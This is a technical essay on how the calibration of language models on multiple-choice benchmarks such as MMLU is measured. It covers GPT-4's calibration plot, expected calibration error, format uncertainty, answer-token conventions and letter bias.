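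OpenAI does not say in the text whether the post-trained model is overconfident or underconfident, and ECE does not show the direction of the error. If the model is overconfident and the error is spread evenly over the wrong letters, an all-options ECE of 0.074 means that its average confidence in its chosen answers is about 15 points above its accuracy, and its curve would be flatter than the diagonal. Overconfidence is more likely, given later work on an open model. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B is well calibrated on MMLU as a base model but significantly overconfident in its post-trained versions.

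### How small an error of 0.007 is

An ECE of 0.007 means an average gap of 0.7 percentage points over all the options, or about 1.4 points on the chosen answers if the errors are evenly spread. OpenAI measured the base model's accuracy on MMLU at 86.4% with five examples in the prompt. At that accuracy, even reckless confidence produces a fairly low all-options ECE. A model that put 100% on every answer it chose, and was right on a share $a$ of the questions, would score

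$$\mathrm{ECE} = \frac{1-a}{2} = \frac{1-0.864}{2} = 0.068$$

The base model's calibration error is about a tenth of the 0.068 it would have if it gave the same answers with complete certainty. That is still a very good result, but 0.068 is a better point of comparison than 1.

A model this accurate probably gives most options a probability near 0 or 1. As an invented example, suppose the subset had 1,000 questions. On 700 of them, the model gives its top letter a probability of 0.99. On the other 300, it gives the top letter 0.57 on average, the runner-up 0.33, and the last two letters 0.05 each. The average top probability is 0.864, in line with the accuracy. Only about 600 of the 4,000 option probabilities, or 15%, lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

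Those 600 probabilities make up nearly all of the visible curve but have little weight in the ECE. If the whole error of 0.007 came from them, the average gap in the middle of the curve would be 0.007 / 0.15, or almost 5 points. One bin with 2% of the probabilities could be 35 points off the diagonal if all the other bins were perfect. A gap that large would be obvious in the plot, but the plot doesn't show whether a given bar represents 20 probabilities or 2,000.

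Chance also affects the ECE. With ten bins of equal width and the 1,000 invented questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected ECE of roughly 0.008. On the full test set of 14,079 questions, this would fall to about 0.002. The GPT-4 base model's ECE of 0.007 is therefore consistent with perfect calibration if OpenAI's subset was about 1,000 questions, but reflects a real, though tiny, calibration error if the subset was most of the benchmark.

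### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI does not state how many questions the subset contains or how it chose them. If it selected certain subjects instead of sampling at random, the subset might not represent the full benchmark. The figure also has no error bars, counts per bin or results by subject.

The prompt for the plot is also unknown. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes two ways of running MMLU. The headline accuracy of 86.4% comes from prompts with five solved examples. For a comparison across languages, OpenAI used three examples and an opening line about a highly knowledgeable AI model answering questions on the subject. It took the most probable of the four letters as the answer, and accuracy in English was 85.5%. OpenAI may have used either of these prompts for the calibration plot, or a different one. It is also unclear whether the post-trained model saw the questions as plain text or as a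 user's message in a chat.

Nothing in the caption settles whether OpenAI rescaled the letter probabilities, but the ECE limits how much this can matter for the base model. Over all the options, the share of correct ones is 0.25. Without rescaling, the average probability is $T/4$, where $T$ is the average total letter probability. The ECE can't be smaller than the difference between these two averages:

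$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge \frac{1-T}{4}$$

With an ECE of 0.007, $T$ must be at least 0.97, so either the base model put almost all its probability on the four letters or OpenAI rescaled the probabilities. The post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 allows a much lower $T$. If OpenAI did not rescale and nearly 30% of that model's probability went to other tokens, such as the first word of a conversational reply, this alone could produce the entire ECE, and the model would be underconfident. Some of the loss of calibration that readers attribute to worse judgement could then come from a chat model's tendency to answer in sentences.

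Outside researchers have had little chance to fill these gaps because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The plot also compares the model only before and after post-training, so it cannot show which stage worsened calibration.

### Contamination of the test questions

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions appear in a model's training data. To check for this, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the test questions and the training data, picked three random 50-character strings from each question and searched for them in the data. A single match counted as contamination. For MMLU, OpenAI checked 1,000 randomly chosen questions and estimated a rate of about 0.6%, which would be around 85 questions in the full test set. The method can miss a question that appears in slightly different words, and it can also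 flag a question wrongly because it ignores the answer and sometimes the options.

Memorised questions cannot explain the small ECE unless there are a great many of them. When a model remembers an answer and gives it a probability of 1, all four options on that question have no calibration error. Such questions only dilute the error on the rest. If $m$ is the share of memorised questions,

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{all}} = (1-m)\,\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{unseen}}$$

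At 0.6%, the correction is too small to see. Even if half the questions had been memorised, the ECE on the unseen ones would be 0.014, still far below the post-trained model's. Subtler effects of exposure are harder to rule out. For example, a model that has seen discussions of a question may lean towards the right option without being certain.

During its checks, OpenAI also found that it had accidentally mixed portions of BIG-bench into the training data. It left BIG-bench out of its reported results, so there is no GPT-4 plot to compare with Anthropic's BIG-bench curves. The accident means that the base model's training text may have included multiple-choice tasks with their answers. It is not evidence that MMLU leaked, since the two collections are separate and OpenAI checked MMLU separately. OpenAI also deliberately added training problems from two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM-8K,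 though these were a tiny fraction of the total. GPT-4's calibration is therefore not clean evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary text alone. In its exam analysis, OpenAI did not explicitly check the post-training data and argued that the dataset was too small to be likely to contain any particular question.

### GPT-4 on medical exams

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, tested GPT-4's calibration on two sets of official practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, one with 2,173 questions and the other with 376. They labeled the answer choices with letters and raised the scores of those letters so that the model would choose one. Their calibration curve uses only the probability of the selected answer. Answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the previous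 model, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

These figures are for the post-trained model. Nori and colleagues call the publicly released version "GPT-4" and the base model, to which they had special access, "GPT-4-base". Their calibration plot is labeled "GPT-4". They compared the two versions only on accuracy, and report that the base model usually scored 3–5% higher. On the second step of the larger exam set, without examples in the prompt, the base model scored 90.6% and the released model 84.8%.

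The medical result therefore doesn't support the claim that GPT-4's base model is calibrated. If anything, it complicates OpenAI's plot for the post-trained model, because a gap of 3 points at high confidence is much smaller than the roughly 15 points that an ECE of 0.074 would suggest for the top choice on MMLU. The two tests differ in subject, prompt, counting method and possibly model version, and the 3 points describe only one part of the medical curve. Still, the results suggest that the loss of calibration after post-training varies a good deal with the test.

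Nori and colleagues conclude that calibration may improve with scale. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differ in training data and post-training as well as in size, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of size. Memorised questions are unlikely to have produced the result. The exam material is behind a paywall, and when Nori and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to reproduce the questions, it could not generate even half-matching copies.

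### Later uses of the plot

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint both panels as evidence that base models are often calibrated. They add no measurement of their own. Their argument concerns hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model generates, and it relies on a weaker kind of calibration than the plot measures. They take the set $A$ of all texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and compare how often the model's own output falls in that set with how often the training text does:

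$$\delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's distribution and $p$ is the training text's distribution. A small $\delta$ requires the two to agree at only one threshold, whereas the ECE covers all confidence levels. OpenAI's plot compares the model with an answer key, while $\delta$ compares it with the training text, which in practice contains errors.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model with a small $\delta$ must make errors when it generates text about facts it could not have learned. This extends a result about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The MMLU plot illustrates the general idea that pretraining favours calibration, but the 2025 version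 of the bound has no calibration term for ordinary multiple-choice questions with one correct option and no "I don't know".

Other authors draw conclusions about post-training that go beyond the figure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the claim that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. The plot does not separate the two methods, and OpenAI found that average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% before post-training to 74.0% after. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites the same report, along with the Anthropic study, for the idea that reinforcement learning "collapses" a model's output distribution, so that nearly all the probability goes to one answer. The post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 is consistent with this, but OpenAI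 did not publish the spread of probabilities that would confirm it.

### Whether the base model "knows what it knows"

The left panel of the GPT-4 plot shows that, on a set of exam questions with four visible options, the base model's probabilities for the answer letters very closely matched how often those answers were correct. This is good evidence for a narrower claim than the one popularised by the title of the Anthropic study, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know". Some of MMLU's answer keys are also wrong, so the plot measures agreement with the key, which sometimes differs from the true answer.

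Knowing what one knows also requires telling known answers from guesses, and a low ECE does not show that a model can do this. A model with GPT-4's accuracy would have an ECE of zero if it gave its top letter a probability of 0.864 on every question and the other letters about 0.045 each. GPT-4's base model separates known answers from guesses better than this if its bars follow the diagonal across the whole scale, because answers with different probabilities then have different chances of being right. How much better depends on how many answers fall in each bin. OpenAI did not report an AUROC, which would have measured this directly.

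Calibration also depends on which questions are sampled. On TruthfulQA's misconception questions, OpenAI found the base model only slightly more accurate than GPT-3.5, and large gains came only with post-training. A model that has learned a popular error from its training text may give it a high probability. OpenAI published no calibration curve for these questions, and the average over MMLU doesn't show how well calibrated the model is on them.

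A model with well-calibrated probabilities can still write false statements. For example, a base model with no information about a person's birthday could spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. This would correctly reflect its uncertainty, but any date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong, and a user who saw only the date could not tell that the model was guessing.

Some evidence suggests that base models are also calibrated on questions without lettered options. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested free-form answers by their meaning instead of their exact wording, and found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. The result depended on whether the model could in effect anticipate its answer before it began to write. Calibration could fail when models reasoned step by step first. In one case, the most common answer was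 almost always right, but the model's confidence was far below 100%. OpenAI's plot avoids this problem because it uses the probability of each letter before the model has written any reasoning.

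## Underconfidence when probability goes to tokens other than the answer letters

A prompt that ends with "Answer:" does not force a base model to continue with a letter. In ordinary text, the answer in words or an explanation may come next instead. Suppose a model produces these numbers:

| Next token | Letter probability | Rescaled letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.70 |
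| C | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| All other tokens | 0.50 | – |

Suppose the answer letters have a total probability of 0.50, and the model's choice, B, has 0.35. A researcher who reads the probabilities directly records a confidence of 0.35, while one who rescales the letter probabilities to sum to 1 records 0.70. If the model is right on 70% of such questions, it looks underconfident by 35 percentage points under the first method and perfectly calibrated under the second.

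The figure of 0.35 correctly gives the probability that the model will write "B" next. But it reflects both the probability that the model will answer with a letter and its confidence in B over the other options, and only the second relates to the subject of the exam.

### How a low total changes the calibration error

If the rescaled probabilities are perfectly calibrated and the total letter probability $T$ is the same on every question, the unscaled top-choice ECE of a model with accuracy $a$ is

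$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{unscaled}} = (1-T)\,a$$

For the answers in the table, the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The error grows with accuracy, so if two models put the same total probability on the answer letters, the more accurate one looks worse calibrated.

A low total probability on the answer letters can also hide overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, but its confidence is 0.80 after the letter probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the letters' total probability was 0.75 before rescaling, the model's unscaled confidence is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which matches its accuracy.

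When the total probability on the answer letters varies between questions, rescaling can also change how answers rank by confidence. An answer with a rescaled probability of 0.50 and a total of 0.90 has an unscaled probability of 0.45. An answer to another question, with a rescaled probability of 0.80 and a total of 0.50, has an unscaled probability of 0.40, so it ranks lower without rescaling even though its share of the letter probability is larger.

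### Llama with and without solved examples

He and colleagues measured these effects in Llama 1 and Llama 2, two generations of Meta's base models, at sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They also tested Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, assistants built on those models. The tasks were MMLU, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA and LogiQA, plus two with only two answer options, CivilComments (whether a comment is toxic) and IMDB (whether a film review is positive).

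Each model answered zero-shot and with five solved examples, or fewer when five were too long to fit, as with the film reviews. He et al. compared two ways of writing the letters. In the "A" format, the model has to produce the letter straight after "Answer:", while in the "(A)" format, the prompt ends with an opening bracket and the letter comes next. In both formats, the confidence is the unscaled probability of the top letter.

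They plotted the MMLU results without printing the values, but the text describes the pattern:

| Base models on MMLU | Chance of answering with a letter | Confidence | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A", zero-shot | Low total letter probability in most models | Below accuracy | High ECE |
| "A", five-shot | Raised by the examples | Close to accuracy | Good |
| "(A)", zero-shot | Shown mainly by the bracket's own probability | Nearer to the five-shot level | Nearer to the five-shot level |

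The zero-shot underconfidence in the "A" format therefore comes with a low total letter probability, as in the invented example. Across all tasks and both formats, large base models given solved examples were the best calibrated. The gap in ECE between zero-shot and five-shot prompts was especially wide for the large models. This follows from the formula above if the total letter probability is similar across model sizes, because large models are more accurate and lose more confidence for the same loss of letter probability.

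Anthropic's researchers had typically found good zero-shot calibration, but they used bracketed letters and apparently rescaled the probabilities, so the two sets of results may not conflict.

Solved examples move the model's probability onto the answer letters by repeating the format. After five questions that each end with "Answer:" and a letter, another letter is the likely continuation. To check whether the choice of examples mattered, He and colleagues tried three sets. The effect on calibration varied by task, and the large base models had the most stable ECE.

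The assistants, by contrast, usually answered with a letter without needing examples, and were overconfident both zero-shot and five-shot. But when He and colleagues wrapped the MMLU questions in a conversation between a user and an assistant, the assistants' zero-shot answers were underconfident in the "A" format and overconfident in the "(A)" format. A single character at the end of the prompt changed the direction of the error, so researchers who tested only one format could have drawn the opposite conclusion from those who tested only the other.

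### What the opening bracket does

With bracketed letters, the model first assigns a probability to the opening bracket and then to each letter that could follow it. If the bracket has a probability of 0.50 after "Answer:" and B has a probability of 0.70 after the bracket, their joint probability is 0.35, the same as B's unscaled probability in the table.

When the prompt already includes the opening bracket, the model doesn't have to predict it. Very little except a letter makes sense after "Answer: (", so the total letter probability should be close to 1 and rescaling should change little. He et al. found that the bracket's probability varied across models and prompts in much the same way as the total letter probability did in the "A" format. This supports their view that most of the uncertainty about the format is in predicting the bracket.

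The bracket also reduces the ambiguity of the letter A, which is both an answer and an English word. After "Answer:", a model may produce "A" as the start of a sentence such as "A latch stores one bit". A researcher who looks only at the next token counts this as choosing the first option, and rescaling does not correct the mistake. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) describes a similar precaution for numerical answers, counting "2" as the answer only if the model then ends its reply, because otherwise the 2 may be the start of "20".

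### Separating the answer from the format

He and colleagues express the idea as a product. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the response and $F$ the response's format, such as starting with a letter or starting with an explanation. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

They call uncertainty in the first factor "answer uncertainty" and uncertainty in the second "format uncertainty". In general, the probability of a response is a sum over all the formats it could belong to. They assume that every response belongs to exactly one format, so the other terms are zero and the sum reduces to one product.

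For the lettered format, $p(F \mid x)$ is the total letter probability and $p(y \mid x, F)$ is the rescaled letter probability, provided that every letter token represents a choice of option. B's probability before rescaling is their product, 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35. Rescaling separates uncertainty about the format from uncertainty about the answer without changing the prompt, as the bracket does.

Neither method shows what the model would have answered in another format. In the example, half of the probability is on other tokens. Some of these may begin responses that give an answer later, such as "The answer is C", and the model might favour different options in those responses. A rescaled 0.70 is the probability of B among responses that begin with a letter, and it is less representative when such responses are rare. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) also warns that, for models that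 reason step by step, neither the unscaled nor the rescaled probability of the first token measures how likely the final answer is.

### Is the answer part calibrated?

The product is only bookkeeping. The substantive claim is that a base model is well calibrated once it has adopted the lettered format. He and colleagues add that solved examples reveal this calibration because they mainly change the format. In their notation, with $S$ as the examples and $F_{\mathrm{MC}}$ as the lettered format,

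$$p(F_{\mathrm{MC}} \mid x, S) \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid x, F_{\mathrm{MC}}, S) \approx p(y \mid x, F_{\mathrm{MC}})$$

Their MMLU results fit this well, since five examples brought confidence close to accuracy and the bracket alone produced part of that improvement. But zero-shot and five-shot calibration still differed somewhat in the "(A)" format, which suggests that the bracket did not fully establish the format or that the examples had some other effect.

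The claim looks less general when the other tasks are included. Base models usually became better calibrated when given examples, but He and colleagues single out Llama 2 70B as fitting the claim most consistently across the seven tasks. The smaller models fitted it less well, and the researchers acknowledge that strong calibration may not hold for every base model.

Rescaling the zero-shot probabilities is a more direct test, because it removes the format factor without adding examples that might also teach the model something. *Mind the Gap* (2025), an earlier paper led by Sanz-Guerrero on how tokenization affects multiple-choice tests, includes rescaled results for one of the same models, Llama 2 7B. Its zero-shot top-choice ECE on MMLU was about 0.012 after rescaling, so little of the underconfidence that He and colleagues saw in the "A" format can have survived. However, the model's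 accuracy was 38.9%, and a well-calibrated model with that accuracy gives few answers high confidence, so this result is weak evidence about calibration at high confidence.

Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model, is a better test:

| Llama 3.1 8B, rescaled | Accuracy | Top-choice ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.93% | 0.0050 |
| Five-shot | 65.78% | 0.0037 |

Both errors are tiny. With about 14,000 questions and ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model of this accuracy would have an ECE between 0.005 and 0.01 by chance, so the difference between the two rows is not meaningful. Once the probabilities were rescaled, this model was well calibrated on MMLU without examples.

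The second half of the claim is only approximately true, because accuracy rose by almost two points. Moving probability from other tokens to the letters cannot change which letter is most likely if every letter's probability grows by the same factor, so the examples must also have changed the relative probabilities of the options.

He and colleagues also used the base model's calibration to correct that of an assistant, Llama 2 Chat 70B. For each task, they divided the assistant's logits by a temperature chosen to bring its probabilities close to the base model's on five questions. Of the methods they compared, only this one improved calibration on all seven tasks, which indirectly supports using the base model as a reference. The method was less dependable within MMLU, where the ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.048 on professional law but rose from 0.072 to 0.150 on jurisprudence.

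### Training on the format or on the choices

If the base model's answer probabilities are already calibrated, training it only to adopt the lettered format should leave them intact. He and colleagues tested this in Llama 1 13B. The usual training objective maximises the logarithm of the response's probability, which splits into two terms:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x, F) + \log p(F \mid x)$$

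With bracketed letters, a researcher can train on either term or both. He and colleagues made three versions of the model:

| Version | Tokens it was trained on | Result on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The opening bracket | Zero-shot accuracy, confidence and ECE close to the base model's five-shot results |
| Choice | The correct letter | Overconfident |
| Mixed | The bracket and the correct letter | Overconfident |

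The training data were pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task was to decide whether the questions in each pair were duplicates. Because the task was so narrow, He and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. They also varied the brackets and labels, using square brackets or numbers in some examples, so that the model would not just memorise one pattern.

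Training on choices causes overconfidence because each training question has a single correct letter, and the objective rewards the model for moving that letter's probability towards 1, even on questions that the model would answer correctly only 70% of the time. The model then gives more extreme probabilities on MMLU too, although it hasn't learned anything new there that would justify them.

Training on either the bracket or the letters also affected the other's probabilities, so He and colleagues describe the split between the two terms as rough. The experiment covers only one model and one two-option training task. It shows that format training can preserve calibration, but they note that it is unclear how to separate format from answer in open-ended questions, where no single token marks the boundary.

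In a separate comparison of the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, instruction tuning and then training on human preferences each raised confidence on MMLU, regardless of how accuracy or the bracket's probability changed. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that preference training makes models concentrate on one option and ignore the others, whether or not that option is correct. It also reports that further training on field-specific knowledge improved the calibration of such models, largely by reducing their confidence in wrong answers. Training on answers can therefore help a model that is already overconfident, even though the Quora training harmed a base model.

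### A letter with or without a space

Rescaling requires the researcher to decide which tokens count as the answer letters. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and a space followed by "D" is token 423. A researcher can end the prompt with "Answer:" and score the token that includes the space, or put the space in the prompt and score the bare letter, and the text looks the same either way.

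Hendrycks et al. and Zheng et al. score the letter together with the space before it, while other researchers score the bare letter. The bare letter is the same token as the label in the list of options, which might help the model connect the two. The letter with a space is closer to the model's training data, because the tokenizer produces that token when it processes "Answer: D" as a whole.

*Mind the Gap* compares the two conventions on MMLU, with zero-shot prompts, rescaled probabilities and a top-choice ECE in ten bins. Five of its base models show the range of effects:

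| Base model | Accuracy, bare letter | Accuracy, space and letter | ECE, bare letter | ECE, space and letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 23.65% | 24.39% | 0.1200 | 0.0405 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.25% | 38.88% | 0.0216 | 0.0115 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | 0.0258 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | 0.0740 | 0.0174 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.38% | 70.99% | 0.0288 | 0.0305 |

Accuracy rose by up to 2.5 points in these models, and the ECE fell sharply in all of them except Qwen 2.5 7B, where it barely changed. Because the probabilities had been rescaled, a higher total letter probability cannot directly explain the improvement. The split of probability among the bare letters must be less reliable. Rescaling therefore doesn't correct every formatting problem, and a researcher who rescales the wrong set of tokens can still measure a large error in a well-calibrated model.

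GPT-Neo's improvement has little to do with knowledge, since its accuracy with either token is near the 25% expected from guessing. Its confidence probably became more even across the options, which is enough to lower the ECE of a model that is guessing.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the token with a space kept its advantage when the prompt changed. Using it lowered the ECE from 0.0192 to 0.0107 with brackets around the letters, and from 0.0682 to 0.0274 with the options listed before the question. Shuffling the options made less difference than the choice of token. When numbers replaced the letters, both conventions gave identical results because Llama's tokenizer always separates the space from a digit. When the model reasoned step by step before choosing, the token with a space still lowered the ECE, from 0.0636 to 0.0375. Accuracy was about six points higher with reasoning, but the ECE was far above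 the 0.0050 achieved without it.

Gu and colleagues recommend adding a space before each letter in the list. This did not help Llama 3.1 8B when the answer token included the space. Accuracy was 63.25% with the extra spaces and 63.93% without them.

Results on five other benchmarks were mostly similar. The largest model tested, Qwen 2.5 72B, gained 11.7 points of accuracy on HellaSwag. Calibration results were less consistent. On ARC-Easy, a set of easier school science questions, using the token that includes the space raised Llama 2 7B's ECE from 0.079 to 0.090.

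A researcher can also add the variants together. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) sums the probabilities of a word's variants, such as "red" with and without a capital and with and without a space. Doing this for answer letters would recover probability that a single variant misses, but it would still count a capital A at the start of a sentence as an answer.

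### What a calibration report needs to state

Measured calibration can depend heavily on these details. For the base model Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report an ECE of 0.0664, 13 times the 0.0050 reported in *Mind the Gap*. Both evaluations used zero-shot prompts, ten bins and letters after "Answer:", and their accuracies are within about a percentage point of each other.

Rescaling could account for the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe taking the probability of each letter from the logits but do not mention rescaling. If ECE covers only the top choice, a model with perfectly calibrated rescaled probabilities, an accuracy of 62.8% and a total letter probability of 0.89 would have an ECE of about 0.066. If ECE covers all the options, the total letter probability would have to be about 0.73 to produce the same ECE. A different answer token could also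 explain part of the difference.

The number of questions may matter even more. All six base-model accuracies in the later paper are multiples of 1/285, which suggests a sample of 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. *Mind the Gap* used 14,042. If the later paper's sample was that small, a perfectly calibrated model with this accuracy would have a top-choice ECE of around 0.05 by chance alone, so the higher figure is weak evidence that Llama 3.1 8B is miscalibrated or that the two papers disagree.

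Readers can interpret an ECE only if they know exactly how the prompt ended, which tokens were scored and whether the probabilities were rescaled. They also need the number of solved examples, the number of questions, the kind and number of bins, and whether the ECE covers the top choice or all the options. Papers should report the average total probability of the answer letters alongside the ECE. If this total is close to 1, rescaling makes little difference, but if it is low, readers need the ECE with and without rescaling to distinguish low probability on the letters from uncertainty about the answer.

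Commercial models' interfaces often return only the most probable tokens, so the probability of any letter not among them is unknown. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), a study of simulated survey answers, uses the top 20 tokens. It gives each missing letter a capped share of the leftover probability and then rescales. If no letter appears, it assigns the same probability to every option. In a calibration test with four options, that last rule would add confidences of 0.25 that did not come from the model, and they would look like well-calibrated guesses.

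*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* uses a stricter rule. It adds up the probability of the valid answers among the top five tokens and, if the sum is below 0.90, excludes the case from any analysis that needs the full distribution. Applied to zero-shot base models, this rule could remove a large share of the questions, including the example with a total of 0.50. The remaining questions would be those the model readily answers with a letter, which may also be the ones it finds easier. Researchers who exclude questions this way should report how many they removed and the model's accuracy on them.

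## Letter bias, "none of the above" and true/false questions

Even when a model is almost certain to produce an answer letter next, it can have a letter bias, meaning that it prefers a particular letter or position in the list regardless of the option there. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two usual explanations. The model may prefer a symbol, for example because "A" is more common than "D" in English text, or it may prefer a position, for example because the last option is the most recent text. An ordinary prompt cannot distinguish between these explanations, because A always labels the first option and D the last.

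### Moving the right answer

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, nine of them base models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. They rearranged the options so that the right answer to every MMLU question stood at A, then did the same for B, C and D. With zero-shot prompts, three of the base models scored as follows:

| Base model | Original order | Right answer at A | At B | At C | At D |
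|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 64.8% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |

Llama 1 30B's score rose or fell by up to 15 points depending on the position of the right answer. Each model scored highest when the right answer was at a different letter. The effect was smallest in Llama 2 70B, the most accurate of the three.

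Zheng and colleagues measure the bias by calculating a model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer is A, B, C or D, and taking the standard deviation of the four results. On zero-shot MMLU, this spread ranged from 4.1 points in Llama 2 70B to 24.2 in Falcon 7B. Five solved examples reduced it in all seven Llama base models (from 8.3 points to 1.8 in Llama 1 65B) but increased it in both Falcon models. Examples can also change which letter a model is biased towards. Llama 1 30B was biased against C without examples and towards it with five.

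The spread can exaggerate the error in a model's probabilities. Suppose a model that knows nothing gives A a probability of 0.28 and the other letters 0.24 each on every question. It always answers A, so its accuracy is 100% when A is right and zero otherwise. That is a spread of 43 points, although the model's probability for A is only 3 points too high.

Simply counting how often a model chooses each letter has a different weakness, because a benchmark may have more right answers at one letter than at another. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) avoids this by rotating the options through every position. A question that gets the same answer in every rotation then adds equally to all the letters, so only questions whose answer changes can tilt the count. The standard deviation of the letter shares splits into two factors:

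$$\text{letter bias} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

The flip rate is how often reordering the options changes the model's answer, and the positional skew is how unevenly its answers to the questions where it changed are spread across the letters. A model with a flip rate of 0.8 and a skew of 0.05 gets the same score as one with a flip rate of 0.2 and a skew of 0.20, although the first is far less stable.

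### Symbol or position?

Zheng and colleagues tried to separate the two preferences by scrambling the order of the letters in one test, so that B might label the first option, and removing the letters in another. In GPT-3.5, a post-trained model, scrambling the letters barely changed the spread on MMLU (5.1 points instead of 5.5), while removing them cut it to 1.0. They concluded that a preference for symbols is the main cause of letter bias.

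The base models fit this conclusion less well. Removing the letters cut the spread from 17.4 points to 2.6 in Llama 1 13B, but only from 8.5 to 7.0 in Llama 1 30B, and it raised the spread from 7.5 to 9.6 in Llama 2 13B. The test also changes the scoring method along with the labels, because without letters the researchers had to score the open models on the full text of each option. The share of a base model's bias that comes from letters rather than positions seems to depend on the model.

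Letter frequency in the training text cannot fully explain the bias either. Models of different sizes in the same family were trained on the same text, but Zheng and colleagues found that they did not consistently favour the same letters. A single model did tend to favour the same letters across subjects and benchmarks.

Solved examples in the prompt also bias a model's answers. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 favour answers that appear often in the prompt or near its end. A GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative when the prompt contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one. The answers in that test were words, but letters could well have the same effect. Five examples cannot be spread evenly over four letters, so in every five-shot MMLU prompt at least one letter is the correct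 answer more than once.

### How pooling hides the bias

A reliability curve usually pools all the letters, and the errors on different letters can then cancel out. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to 1,000 options labelled A and 1,000 labelled D:

| Letter | Options | Stated probability | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.50 | 400 | 40% |
| D | 1,000 | 0.50 | 600 | 60% |
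| Pooled | 2,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 50% |

The pooled point lies exactly on the diagonal, although the model is overconfident by 10 points on A and underconfident by 10 on D. Anthropic's main curves and OpenAI's plot for GPT-4 both pool the letters, so neither rules out a letter bias.

Llama 2 7B may be a real case. In Zheng and colleagues' zero-shot test on MMLU, its average probability for the chosen letter was 36.2%, close to its accuracy of 35.8%, but its accuracy had a spread of 23 points across letters. Its ECE in *Mind the Gap* was also very low. But the model is weak, so its probabilities may have been only slightly wrong for each letter. Separate reliability curves for A, B, C and D would settle this, but neither paper gives them.

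There is little evidence on newer base models. *Mind the Gap* shuffled the answer options randomly five times and found that this had less effect than the choice of answer token. But shuffling spreads the right answers over all four letters, so a preference for one letter largely cancels out in the total accuracy and can also cancel out in the pooled ECE. A test that moves every right answer to the same letter would be more sensitive.

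### Estimating a prior over letters

Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of a fixed preference for that letter and the model's belief in the option beside it. With $d_i$ as the letter and $o$ as the option it labels,

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\,P_{\text{belief}}(o)$$

To find the prior, the researcher shows a question in four rotations, so that each option stands beside each letter once. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaged over the four rotations, the belief term is the same for every letter, so any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior:

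$$P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{I}\log P_{\text{observed}}(d_i \mid I)\Bigr)$$

Here $I$ runs over the four rotations, and softmax is the same formula that turns logits into probabilities. Estimating the prior requires no answer key. Zheng and colleagues estimated it on 5% of the questions, averaged the results, and divided the letter probabilities on the remaining questions by that average. This took only 15% more computation than an ordinary test.

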